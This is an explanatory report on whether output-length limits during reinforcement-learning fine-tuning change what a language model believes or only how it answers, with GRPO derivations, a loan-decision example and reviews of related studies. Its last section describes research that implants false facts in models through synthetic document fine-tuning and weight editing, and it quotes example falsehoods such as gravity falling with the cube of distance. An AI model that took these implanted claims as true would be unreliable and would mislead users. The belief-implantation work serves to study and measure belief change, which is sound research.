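# Does limiting output length during fine-tuning change what a model learns to represent?

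## Background: what is limited, what is trained and what is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training the same network further for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is one way to fine-tune, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. During RL, the developers may let the model write pages of reasoning before each answer, or they may limit its output, in the extreme case to one word.

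People usually limit output length to save compute, but the effect on the rest of the model is much less clear. A model rewarded only for the right "yes" or "no" may learn a narrow habit of answering and otherwise stay the same. Or the training may change what the model treats as true about the subject, in which case the change should also appear in tasks it wasn't trained on. It is also unclear whether training with long reasoning is any more likely to change what the model treats as true. No known study trains one model both ways on the same data and then tests its beliefs by examining its internal representations. The evidence therefore has to be assembled from separate studies, and interpreting it depends heavily on knowing which kind of limit each study concerns.

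### From text to training signal

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates how a model processes them with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". To write more than one token, the system picks a likely one, appends it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

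The type of network in question, the transformer, has one feature that matters for looking inside it. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + F_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_{\ell}$ is whatever that layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add, information from an early layer can persist to the last one, and an experimenter can stop halfway and ask what the vector already encodes.

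Fine-tuning changes the functions $F_{\ell}$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of that field, describes the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people collect pairs of prompts and good responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce those responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the responses the model itself produces, so it needs no example responses to copy. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding it can run the tests, so the reward is often 1 or 0.

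A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Murphy mentions a deflationary view that the extra tokens are extra steps of computation. A single token gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a model that writes 500 tokens before answering gets 500 more passes. In reasoning RL, the model writes a chain of thought before the rewarded answer, while in direct-answer RL it writes no reasoning because only the bare answer earns reward.

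Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on old loan applications. Each prompt describes an applicant, the model must output "yes" or "no", and the reward is 1 if the output agrees with what the records show about repayment. (The example is invented, though researchers have also tested models on loan decisions.) The bank uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which many of the relevant experiments use. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

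$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For an applicant who defaulted, the correct answer is "no". If a group of five responses contains four "yes" answers and one "no", the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.2, and their standard deviation is 0.4 if one divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The "no" response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each "yes" response gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. Training then makes the tokens of the "no" response more likely and those of the "yes" responses less likely. Every token in a response has the same advantage, regardless of the response's length.

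The advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group. If all five responses had been "no", every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) notes for questions that are much too easy or much too hard. One variant, Dr. GRPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes briefly, drops the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages above would become 0.8 and −0.2. In all these versions, the advantage doesn't depend on *why* the model produced "no", so a lucky guess gets the same value as a sound assessment of the applicant.

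### Kinds of output limit

In this report, an output limit is any training rule that keeps the model's written output short. These rules vary greatly in strength, and their names don't reliably indicate how strong they are.

The strictest limit is an exact-match reward for the bare answer. In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models that take both images and text. The prompt ended "Please directly output the answer", and the reward was 1 only if the whole output was identical to the correct label, so even one sentence of explanation would reduce it to 0. The comparison models had to write their thinking between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and earned one reward for the format and one for the answer.

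A hard token cap cuts the response off at a fixed length, and its strictness depends on that length. A three-token cap would have much the same effect as exact match, while the 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* leave room for a full worked solution to a school problem. Caps can also go unnoticed among an experiment's settings. Li and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in their mathematics runs and kept such settings equal across methods, so the models that were meant to think also had to do so within a fairly tight cap.

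Some caps apply only when people use the finished model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba, describes a thinking budget, which is a limit the user sets on the length of the model's reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that limit, the system stops it and inserts an instruction to answer now. This shortens the output without changing the network, so it cannot by itself alter what the model has learned.

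Qwen3 models are hybrids with a think mode and a no-think mode. In think mode, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and then responds. In no-think mode, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them, which forms an empty thinking block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the model has learned in training to respond directly after this empty block. The response can still contain long step-by-step work, and the Qwen3 developers allowed up to 32,768 tokens in both modes on most of their tests.

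Models use that room. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO in no-think mode. Its average response on competition mathematics grew from about 2,700 tokens before training to 7,200 after. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, took a different reasoning model and, without any training, filled its thinking block with a dummy sentence saying that the thinking was over. The model used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens than in its normal mode, but it still wrote out a stepwise solution, which is much longer than a bare answer. Prompts that only ask for brevity are even less reliable at preventing reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that models may often reason even after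 an explicit instruction to skip to the answer.

The block still affects performance. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7 in think mode and 40.1 in no-think mode, with the same token allowance. But a study that reports a gain from RL "without thinking" does not show a gain from direct answers unless it also reports response lengths.

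A length penalty lowers the reward as a response gets longer but doesn't forbid any particular length. A correct answer after 500 tokens therefore gets a higher reward than a correct answer after 5,000. Ma and colleagues list several methods of this kind. Depending on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for a correct answer, responses may become slightly shorter or shrink to something close to direct answers.

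The mildest limit is a cap so long that most people would not call it a limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes RL that rewarded correct answers and the right format, with responses capped at 32,768 tokens. After 8,200 training steps, the developers raised the cap to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, so even the earlier cap had apparently been limiting both.

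### Three accounts of what the training does

Suppose that in the bank's records, most applicants who had been in their job for less than a year failed to repay. Before training, the model mostly outputs "yes" for such people. After direct-answer RL, it outputs "no". At least three things could explain this change.

The training may have produced an answer mapping, which is a learned link from features of the question, here a recent starting date, to the rewarded answer, with the rest of the model unchanged. It may instead have produced a belief change, so that the model now treats recent employees as worse risks. This would show in its answers to new questions, in its responses when challenged, and in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The third possibility is reactivation, in which the model had already learned the connection between short employment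 and default from its original training text, and RL only got it to use that connection when answering loan questions.

Researchers take reactivation seriously as an explanation for behaviour that appears during training. *DeepSeek-R1* presents reflection and the search for alternative solutions as behaviour that emerged through RL. Murphy reports that many researchers dispute this because the base model had probably seen such reasoning in its original training data. Murphy also says that RL can "expose" or "amplify" abilities already present. Zhu and colleagues argue similarly that no-think training in hybrid models largely brings back the reasoning of think mode.

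One can apply the three accounts to the loan model using a question reworded to reverse the answer, an open question without "yes" or "no", and a measurement of the applicant's risk from the model's activations. Researchers commonly take this measurement with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a property from activations.

| Account | Reworded: "Is this applicant likely to miss payments?" | Open: "How does time in a job affect the risk of default?" | Internal reading of risk |
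|---|---|---|---|
| Answer mapping | Tends to stay "no", which is now wrong | Same reply as before training | Same as before training, though the loan answer has changed |
| Belief change | "Yes" | Reply moves towards higher risk for recent employees | Moves, even in texts that ask for no loan decision |
| Reactivation | "Yes" | Same reply as before training, and that reply already linked short employment to default | High risk was readable before training; the loan answer now depends on it |

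The reworded question distinguishes the three accounts only if the rewording breaks the link that the mapping relies on. Swapping "applicant" for "customer" would not break it, so all three accounts would predict the same "no". The mapping could also be broader than described in the table and cover several phrasings, so a correct "yes" is stronger evidence against the narrow version of the mapping account than against the account as a whole.

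The open question has a different problem. Answer mapping and reactivation both predict that the reply will not change, so telling them apart requires the *original* model's reply, which an experimenter must record before training starts. The internal reading has a similar problem. A probe may find the applicant's risk in the original model even though the model's answer did not depend on it. To show that the trained model's answer does depend on it, an experimenter has to alter the activations and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

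The accounts are also compatible. The same training run could reactivate an old association about employment and create a crude mapping for some oddity of the bank's application form. Researchers can hope to find out how much of a given change each account explains.

### In what sense a model has beliefs

Whether a language model internally distinguishes true claims from false ones and uses the distinction to choose its output is an empirical question. Some writers object to the word "belief" here because, they say, a language model only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as four standards for a belief-like representation, which a representation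 can meet to varying degrees.

Others define belief by its effects. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This definition borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and makes no claim about consciousness. The same paper warns that language models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, because a change in the prompt easily shifts them and a model may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) combines behavioural and internal criteria. It defines a belief as deep to the extent that the model applies it in related contexts, maintains it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. The definition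 of belief change given above closely follows this one.

Some evidence suggests that the behavioural notion of belief fits language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, and used 16 different prompts for each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model acts on something like a belief, a single number inferred from some of its outputs on a case should predict its other outputs on that case. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. This slightly complicates research on output limits, because much of it trains small models. Li and colleagues used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters in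 their main experiments, and Zhu and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 8 billion. If such models hold only loosely organised beliefs before training, failing to find a belief change in them may tell us little about larger models.

Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief changes as a model works through a chain of thought. The loan model might lean one way right after reading the application and another way 2,000 tokens later in the same response. Any comparison of direct-answer RL with reasoning RL therefore has to fix the point at which it measures the belief.

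## How an output limit changes what reinforcement learning reinforces

In direct-answer RL the whole output can be a single token, and then a few lines of algebra give the learning signal exactly. Before the network picks a token, it gives every possible answer $a$ a score $z_a$, known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If answer $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, the expected reward is $J = \sum_b p(b)\,r(b)$. GRPO is one of the policy-gradient methods, which change the network in the direction that increases $J$. Increasing $z_a$ makes $a$ more likely and every other answer less likely, at the rate

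$$\frac{\partial p(b)}{\partial z_a} = p(b)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(a)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same answer and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r(b)$ and summing over all answers gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = p(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

So the gradient on an answer's logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the same identity for RL in general.

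Suppose an applicant defaulted and the bank's model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 0.6. The expected reward is 0.6, so the gradient on the logit of "no" is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24, and on the logit of "yes" it is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24. With two possible answers, the gradient's size is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives. It peaks at 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and falls to about 0.02 when $p = 0.02$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the gradient shrink less. In a large group that deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the gradient becomes 0.49 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.02$.

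Like the GRPO advantage, this push takes no account of how the network arrived at "no".

### What a longer output adds

The probability of a long response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a response $y$ to question $x$ with advantage $A$, the update is

$$A \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $y_{<t}$ is everything it has written so far. If the answer is right, every reasoning step before it also becomes more likely, including the useless ones. The usual GRPO objective, which Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, write out in full, also divides the sum by the length of the response. In a 500-token response the answer token then carries one five-hundredth of the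 weight, whereas in a one-token response it carries all of it.

Over many samples, the pushes on useless steps mostly cancel out. The one-token formula holds at each position, with the expected reward after a step in place of $r(a)$. Suppose the loan model, partway through its reasoning, has a 25 percent chance of writing next that the applicant has just changed jobs. If it answers correctly 90 percent of the time after that remark and 50 percent of the time otherwise, its average accuracy from that point is 60 percent, and the push on the remark is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.075. A remark that makes no difference to the answer gets a push of zero on average.

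Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that rewarding only the final answer can be enough to teach a method. Their task presents two chains of linked points in scrambled order and asks for the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. The model may write as many intermediate points as it likes, and only the last one counts. Moving back and forth along the right chain would eventually earn nearly the full reward, yet training converges on moving straight to the end. The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and a slight initial preference for stepping forwards. It also requires training examples that start near the end of a chain; without them, learning time grows exponentially with the chain's length. Easier examples also helped when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model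 on systems of equations. The model reached 52.9 percent on the hardest level when trained on that level alone and 96.2 percent when easier levels were mixed in.

When written steps don't raise the success rate, the reward doesn't favor responses that include them. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that training an audio model with plain GRPO, with no length penalty, drove its average response length towards zero. A model can therefore learn to answer directly even without an output limit.

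### One token still trains every layer

It is tempting to think that a one-word answer trains only the last layers, the ones nearest the output. The chain rule rules this out. If $\theta_\ell$ stands for the parameters of layer $\ell$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \sum_a \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a}\,\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial \theta_\ell}$$

Every layer adds to the residual stream, from which the network computes the logits, so every layer affects $z_a$, both directly and through the layers above it. The 0.24 from the loan example therefore leads to an update in every layer that the developers haven't frozen.

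There is some evidence that short targets produce larger gradients than long ones, especially in the early layers. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, computed SFT gradients for the same questions with a bare answer, a short explanation or a detailed chain of thought as the target. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on algebra word problems, they measured how much gradient size differed between neighbouring layers. For one of the attention matrices, this difference averaged 37.3 in the early layers with bare answers and 1.15 with detailed chains. In the last layers, the figures were 3.9 and 0.33.

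I would not infer much from this about how deep the learning goes. The SFT loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a fluent explanation are easy to predict, which by itself makes the average gradient small. In RL, the model also trains on answers it sampled itself, so it assigns them a higher probability than it might assign an outside label. A large gradient on one example may also cancel against the gradient on the next.

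Whether a change on one question spreads to another depends on what the two have in common inside the network. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) derives this for a simplified model in which each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$. Reinforcing output $z$ changes the logit of $y$ in proportion to the inner product $\langle \phi(z), \phi(y) \rangle$, so the logits of outputs with overlapping features move together and those of unrelated outputs don't change. The same algebra applies across questions if the features describe question and answer jointly. Training on the loan question will then shift the answer to a question about missed payments if both answers depend on an internal estimate of risk, but may hardly affect it if the loan answer can change through features specific to the loan form.

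### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The output limit also restricts which methods reinforcement learning can reinforce. Without written steps, the model has to get from question to answer in one pass through its layers. Each token it writes adds another pass, which can build on what it wrote before.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference that written steps make on a task where each step needs the result of the one before. The model reads a list of rotations of an object and names the final orientation, out of 60 possibilities. (Formally, it multiplies elements of the group $A_5$.) Small transformers that wrote the orientation after each rotation solved every length up to 128. Without written steps, a network with 2 layers tracked the orientation for about 8 rotations, one with 4 layers for about 30 and one with 8 layers for about 110. Accuracy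 collapsed beyond those lengths, even though training had supplied the correct orientation after every rotation, which is far more help than a reward at the end.

RL doesn't lift the limit. In experiments by He and colleagues, additional models trained with RL on the final answer alone scored between 0.71 and 0.80 with their chain of thought. When filler replaced the chain, they scored between 0.014 and 0.019, about the same as guessing (0.017). Filler tokens let the network do more work in parallel, but their content is fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result from one pass to the next. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a related limit for their chains of points. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably name the end point in one step on all inputs.

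These theorems concern inputs that grow without bound. For inputs of ordinary size, such as a loan application, what the model has learned to do in one pass may matter more than what its depth allows. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 62 percent of four-rotation problems right with its full chain of thought and at most 3 percent without it. It is much deeper than the 8-layer network that tracked 110 rotations, so depth can hardly be the obstacle at four. It had never trained to do this task without a chain of thought. Training under an output limit might in principle close part of such a gap.

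### Parity: representable in one pass, but hard to learn

Tsilivis and colleagues study parity, the product of a list of $d$ numbers that are each +1 or −1. A shallow transformer can represent the solution, so depth is not an obstacle. But learning it from only questions and final answers is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$, because changing any one number reverses the answer and no smaller group of numbers provides any information about it. When the running products are written out, each step is a single multiplication, which is easy to learn.

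The training data mixes the two forms. A share $p$ of the examples shows all the running products and the rest show only the answer. Next-token prediction teaches the model both: it writes a long, correct response with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of being right. When it always takes the most likely next token, it fails if $p$ is below 1/3. The first running product is just $x_1$, and a guess equals $x_1$ half the time, so after writing $x_1$ the chance that the response is a long one is

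$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which exceeds one half only when $p > 1/3$. Below that, stopping is the likelier continuation.

RL then increases the share of long responses. If training keeps only correct responses, it keeps all the long ones and half of the short ones, so the share of long responses goes from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$. Starting at 10 percent, the share rises to 18, 31 and 47 percent in three rounds, and accuracy rises with it. In experiments with 50 numbers and a quarter of the data in long form, transformers stayed at chance through millions of training sequences. A short run of GRPO that rewarded only the final token brought them to full accuracy, while their responses grew from 1 token to 50.

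This is close to the reactivation account, since the model could already write correct long responses and RL made it do so consistently. The formal proof is narrower than the experiments. It covers a series of linear predictors, a training method that fine-tunes on the model's own correct responses, and a reward that checks the whole chain. It also requires the original data to contain correct demonstrations that aren't exponentially rare and that all take their steps in the same order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) found that when demonstrations of parity vary the order of their steps, the number of examples a transformer needs grows almost linearly with the number of relevant inputs, instead of staying nearly constant. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chained version of parity on which ordinary SFT followed by RL fails for lack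 of samples.

Direct-answer RL would remove the route that worked. Guesses would still earn reward half the time, and the gradient on each question would be the largest possible, 0.25. But the gradients from different questions would have no simple feature in common and would largely cancel. Very small cases are an exception. With 11 or 12 numbers, some of the transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues trained by next-token prediction alone learned to give the parity in one token after a very long run.

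A different theory suggests that written steps make errors more likely on some questions. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering as a choice among $N$ options and derives an error bound proportional to $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ now stands for the number of dimensions in which inputs effectively vary. Splitting the choice into steps replaces one large term with a sum of small ones. With $d = 2$, a direct choice among 1,000 answers contributes 1,000 to the bound, while three successive choices among 10 contribute 30. A yes-or-no question can't be split into smaller choices, so extra steps only add chances to go wrong. Parity also has just two answers, but it requires written steps. The theory conflicts with this result because its bound assumes that inputs with the same answer lie together in one region, and parity violates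 that assumption as badly as a task can. Loan decisions probably fit the assumption better, since similar applicants tend to have similar outcomes.

### Finding a right answer to reinforce

GRPO can only reinforce a right answer that the model has sampled. If each of $G$ samples is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose a model gets a hard question right 2 percent of the time when it answers directly and 30 percent of the time when it reasons first. A group of 8 direct answers has a $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15 percent, chance of including at least one right answer. The other 85 percent of direct-answer groups contain eight rewards of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If the model reasons first, the chance of at least one right answer in 8 samples is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94 percent.

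Models can be far more accurate when they have intermediate steps to work from. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked eleven models to add five four-digit numbers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 0.9 percent of the time when it had to answer immediately and 95.2 percent of the time when the prompt included the partial sums. The comparison overstates the benefit of the model's own reasoning, because the experimenters supplied correct partial sums and left the model only one addition to do. Hanna and Corrado also prove that RL leads a model to think only where the initial model already does better after thinking.

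A high success rate can also waste samples, because groups in which every answer is right have zero advantage. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the total probability that a group gives no signal the silent-group rate, which is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a success rate of 95.2 percent, about two thirds of groups of eight would be silent. At 30 percent, hardly any are silent because every answer is right.

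Short answers use few tokens, so drawing more samples can partly make up for a lower success rate. About 141 one-token samples with a 2 percent success rate give the same 94 percent chance of at least one right answer as 8 reasoned responses with a 30 percent success rate, and they total fewer tokens than one 500-token response. More samples don't help on questions where the success rate is zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such questions a dead zone, and ordinary GRPO found a solution within 16 samples for only about 35 percent of the paper's hard problems.

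Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem almost entirely. If a model guesses at random, 99 percent of its groups of eight answers will include both right and wrong ones. The bank's direct-answer RL would have a strong signal from the first step, but much of that signal would reward lucky guesses.

### What a hard cap does to unfinished responses

Under a token cap, a response that runs out of room has no final answer and normally scores zero, however good the reasoning was. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, separates the resulting objective into two factors. For each question,

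$$\text{expected reward} = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

Training can raise the reward by making more responses finish or by making finished responses more accurate. If 60 percent of responses finish and half of those are right, the expected reward is 0.30. If 90 percent finish, the expected reward rises to 0.45 with no improvement in accuracy. It would still rise to 0.405 if accuracy among finished responses fell to 45 percent.

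Something like this happened in Skywork's first training stage, where a cap of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40 percent of responses at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the overall reward rose mainly because more responses finished. Accuracy among the finished responses dropped sharply during those steps and only then began to recover. The drop may partly be a selection effect, since the responses that newly fit under the cap probably belong to harder questions.

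The penalty for being cut off applies to every token in the response. Suppose a group of five responses to one question are all on course for the right answer, but the cap cuts off three. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about 1.22 for each finished response and −0.82 for each unfinished one. Training makes the correct steps in the unfinished responses less likely.

Developers can instead mask responses that run over the cap, giving them an advantage of zero. When the Skywork developers also left these responses out of the group average, accuracy among finished responses went up, but more and more responses ran over the cap because the model was no longer penalised for failing to finish, and the overall reward fell. With a cap long enough for nearly all responses to finish, the masked model was no more accurate than the unmasked one, so the developers kept the penalty.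 *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking stabilised training under shorter caps but gave worse results in the last stage, when the cap was about 32,000 tokens.

As the cap shrinks towards a few tokens, responses that include reasoning no longer finish, so only direct answers earn reward. A reasoning model trained under such a cap without preparation may produce groups in which every response is cut off. The advantages in these groups are all zero, so the model learns nothing from them, including how to be brief.

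### Predictions

None of this theory measures beliefs, but together with the experiments it suggests where the two forms of training should differ.

Direct-answer RL should favour an answer mapping when a visible feature of the question predicts the reward and the training questions share one format. The bank's data would meet both conditions if a code on the form happened to predict repayment. Direct-answer RL should also favour an answer mapping when the full computation is too long for one pass, because the model can then earn reward only by using partial regularities. Models may settle for such regularities even when one pass would be enough. On a variant of the rotation task that a shallow network could in principle solve completely, He and colleagues found that models without written steps learned only the part of the answer that depends on counting the inputs. The models guessed the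 rest and got one in four answers right.

An output limit should force a model to do useful computation within its layers if the computation fits into one forward pass, the questions are varied enough that shortcuts fail, and the model already gets some direct answers right. The one-token solutions to small parity problems show that this can happen, though those models learned through next-token prediction rather than RL and needed a great deal of training. RL does not necessarily teach a model to use extra capacity for internal computation. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied RL to a chess model that could pass vectors to itself between steps instead of words, and found no evidence that the model relied on the vectors' content before or after training.

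A model can also learn to compute more in its layers without changing what it believes. The loan model could learn to work out an applicant's debt-to-income ratio without writing it out, and still treat recent employees exactly as before. Its beliefs are likely to change only if the easiest way to improve its loan answers is to change an estimate of risk that it also uses to answer other questions.

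A mild cap should do little of either, as long as the necessary steps still fit. With reasoning RL, the layers have less to work out in a single pass, since the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. The model may therefore become much better at loan decisions by learning to write "check how long the applicant has been employed", while its internal estimate of risk, measured before it writes anything, stays the same.

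## How to tell a changed belief from a changed answer

A higher score on loan questions does not show whether the model's estimate of risk has changed. That takes other tests, which researchers can calibrate on models whose beliefs someone has deliberately tried to change. Slocum and colleagues created such models by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They judged the results by generality, robustness and internal representation, their three criteria for a deep belief. The experiments involved no RL and no output limit, so they can show how well the tests work but not what short-answer training does.

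Nine of the facts were egregiously false, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Five were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The other ten were false news events, half from before the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training text ends) and half from after it. Plausibility, measured as the probability the original model gave to the false option in a two-way choice, predicted how well a fact would take hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

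Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, and used the most effective one. This leaves the network unchanged. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the weights of a single layer so that a subject such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, of about 500 tokens each, written as if the false fact were true. The target model then trained on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages, by next-token prediction. The false belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

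### Rewording and new formats

The easiest test is to reword the question. A changed belief should persist under any wording that keeps the meaning, but an answer mapping should fail once the wording breaks the link it relies on. The SDF models passed this test. Although their documents were all in English, they gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and adding up to ten distracting clauses to a question made no difference. These results make it unlikely that the models were just reacting to keywords, but they don't establish belief, because prompted models did just as well in translation and later tests showed that those models dropped the facts easily.

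Rewording can also miss a real belief change. A model that has spent its training answering "yes" or "no" may reply to an open question with one word, which a judge would probably mark as ambiguous. One way round this is to ignore the generated text and compare the probabilities of two possible answers. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used this method to find out whether SDF makes models treat unrelated invented things as real. They gave models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (no such drug exists) and computed

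$$b = \frac{\tilde P(\text{real})}{\tilde P(\text{real}) + \tilde P(\text{fictional})}$$

where $\tilde P$ is the probability of an answer, adjusted for its length in tokens.

Nutter and colleagues kept only 7 of 15 candidate phrasings, on which the unmodified models separated real from made-up things by more than 50 percentage points. On most of those seven, the two answers together still typically had less than 5 percent of the total probability, so $b$ compared two continuations that the model would rarely write. As a check, they sampled eight replies to each prompt and had another model judge them. The two measures correlated at 0.974 across models, training stages and kinds of entity, though the levels sometimes differed. For SDF versions of Qwen3-14B, the probability that well-known fictional things were real was 53 percent by $b$ and 30 percent by the sampled replies. This check would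 be especially useful after reasoning RL, because a model that usually starts with a chain of thought may leave very little probability for an immediate "yes" or "no".

### Consequences of the trained fact

A harder test is to ask questions that don't mention the fact but whose answers depend on it. After implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F in a model, Slocum and colleagues asked it for the code of a smart oven, the safety rules of a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. One could similarly ask the loan model how much a lender should set aside for losses in a town where a new factory hired most of the borrowers this year. The figure should be larger than before training if the model's belief changed, and the same if only its answer mapping did.

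Prompted and SDF models mostly used the false facts in such tasks, though less so when the facts were egregiously false. The AlphaEdit models mostly did not use them. AlphaEdit often taught the model one aspect of a fact without connecting it to anything else, much as one would expect from an answer mapping.

Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on the consequence tests. If RL works similarly, a bank that trains a model on a single question format would probably get better loan answers but few wider effects.

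A model can pass a consequence test by using a claim it doesn't hold, as the prompted models apparently did. It can also hold the belief and fail because the inference is too long, especially when it has to answer in one pass. Scores mean little without the original model's score for comparison. For example, the unmodified Llama already favored many of the false accounts of recent events, because the true events had been surprising.

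### Challenge and extended reflection

If the rest of the network still represents recent employees as safe borrowers, asking the model to reconsider should bring back the old answer. A changed belief should be more likely to survive that request. Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". SDF models gave the implanted answer only slightly less often than before, while prompted models gave it much less often. The same difference appeared when the models had to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and when they debated an opposing model over four turns. Implanted beliefs in egregious facts were less robust. One SDF model used the inverse-cube law of gravity in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that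 stated it.

Reflection is the version of this test most relevant to output limits, because a model trained on bare answers can be allowed to reason before it responds. In an SDF-trained Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to belief in six implanted facts. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training does not reward models for criticising their deeply held beliefs. If so, surviving reflection is weaker evidence of a changed belief than it seems, because a fairly shallow change might survive too.

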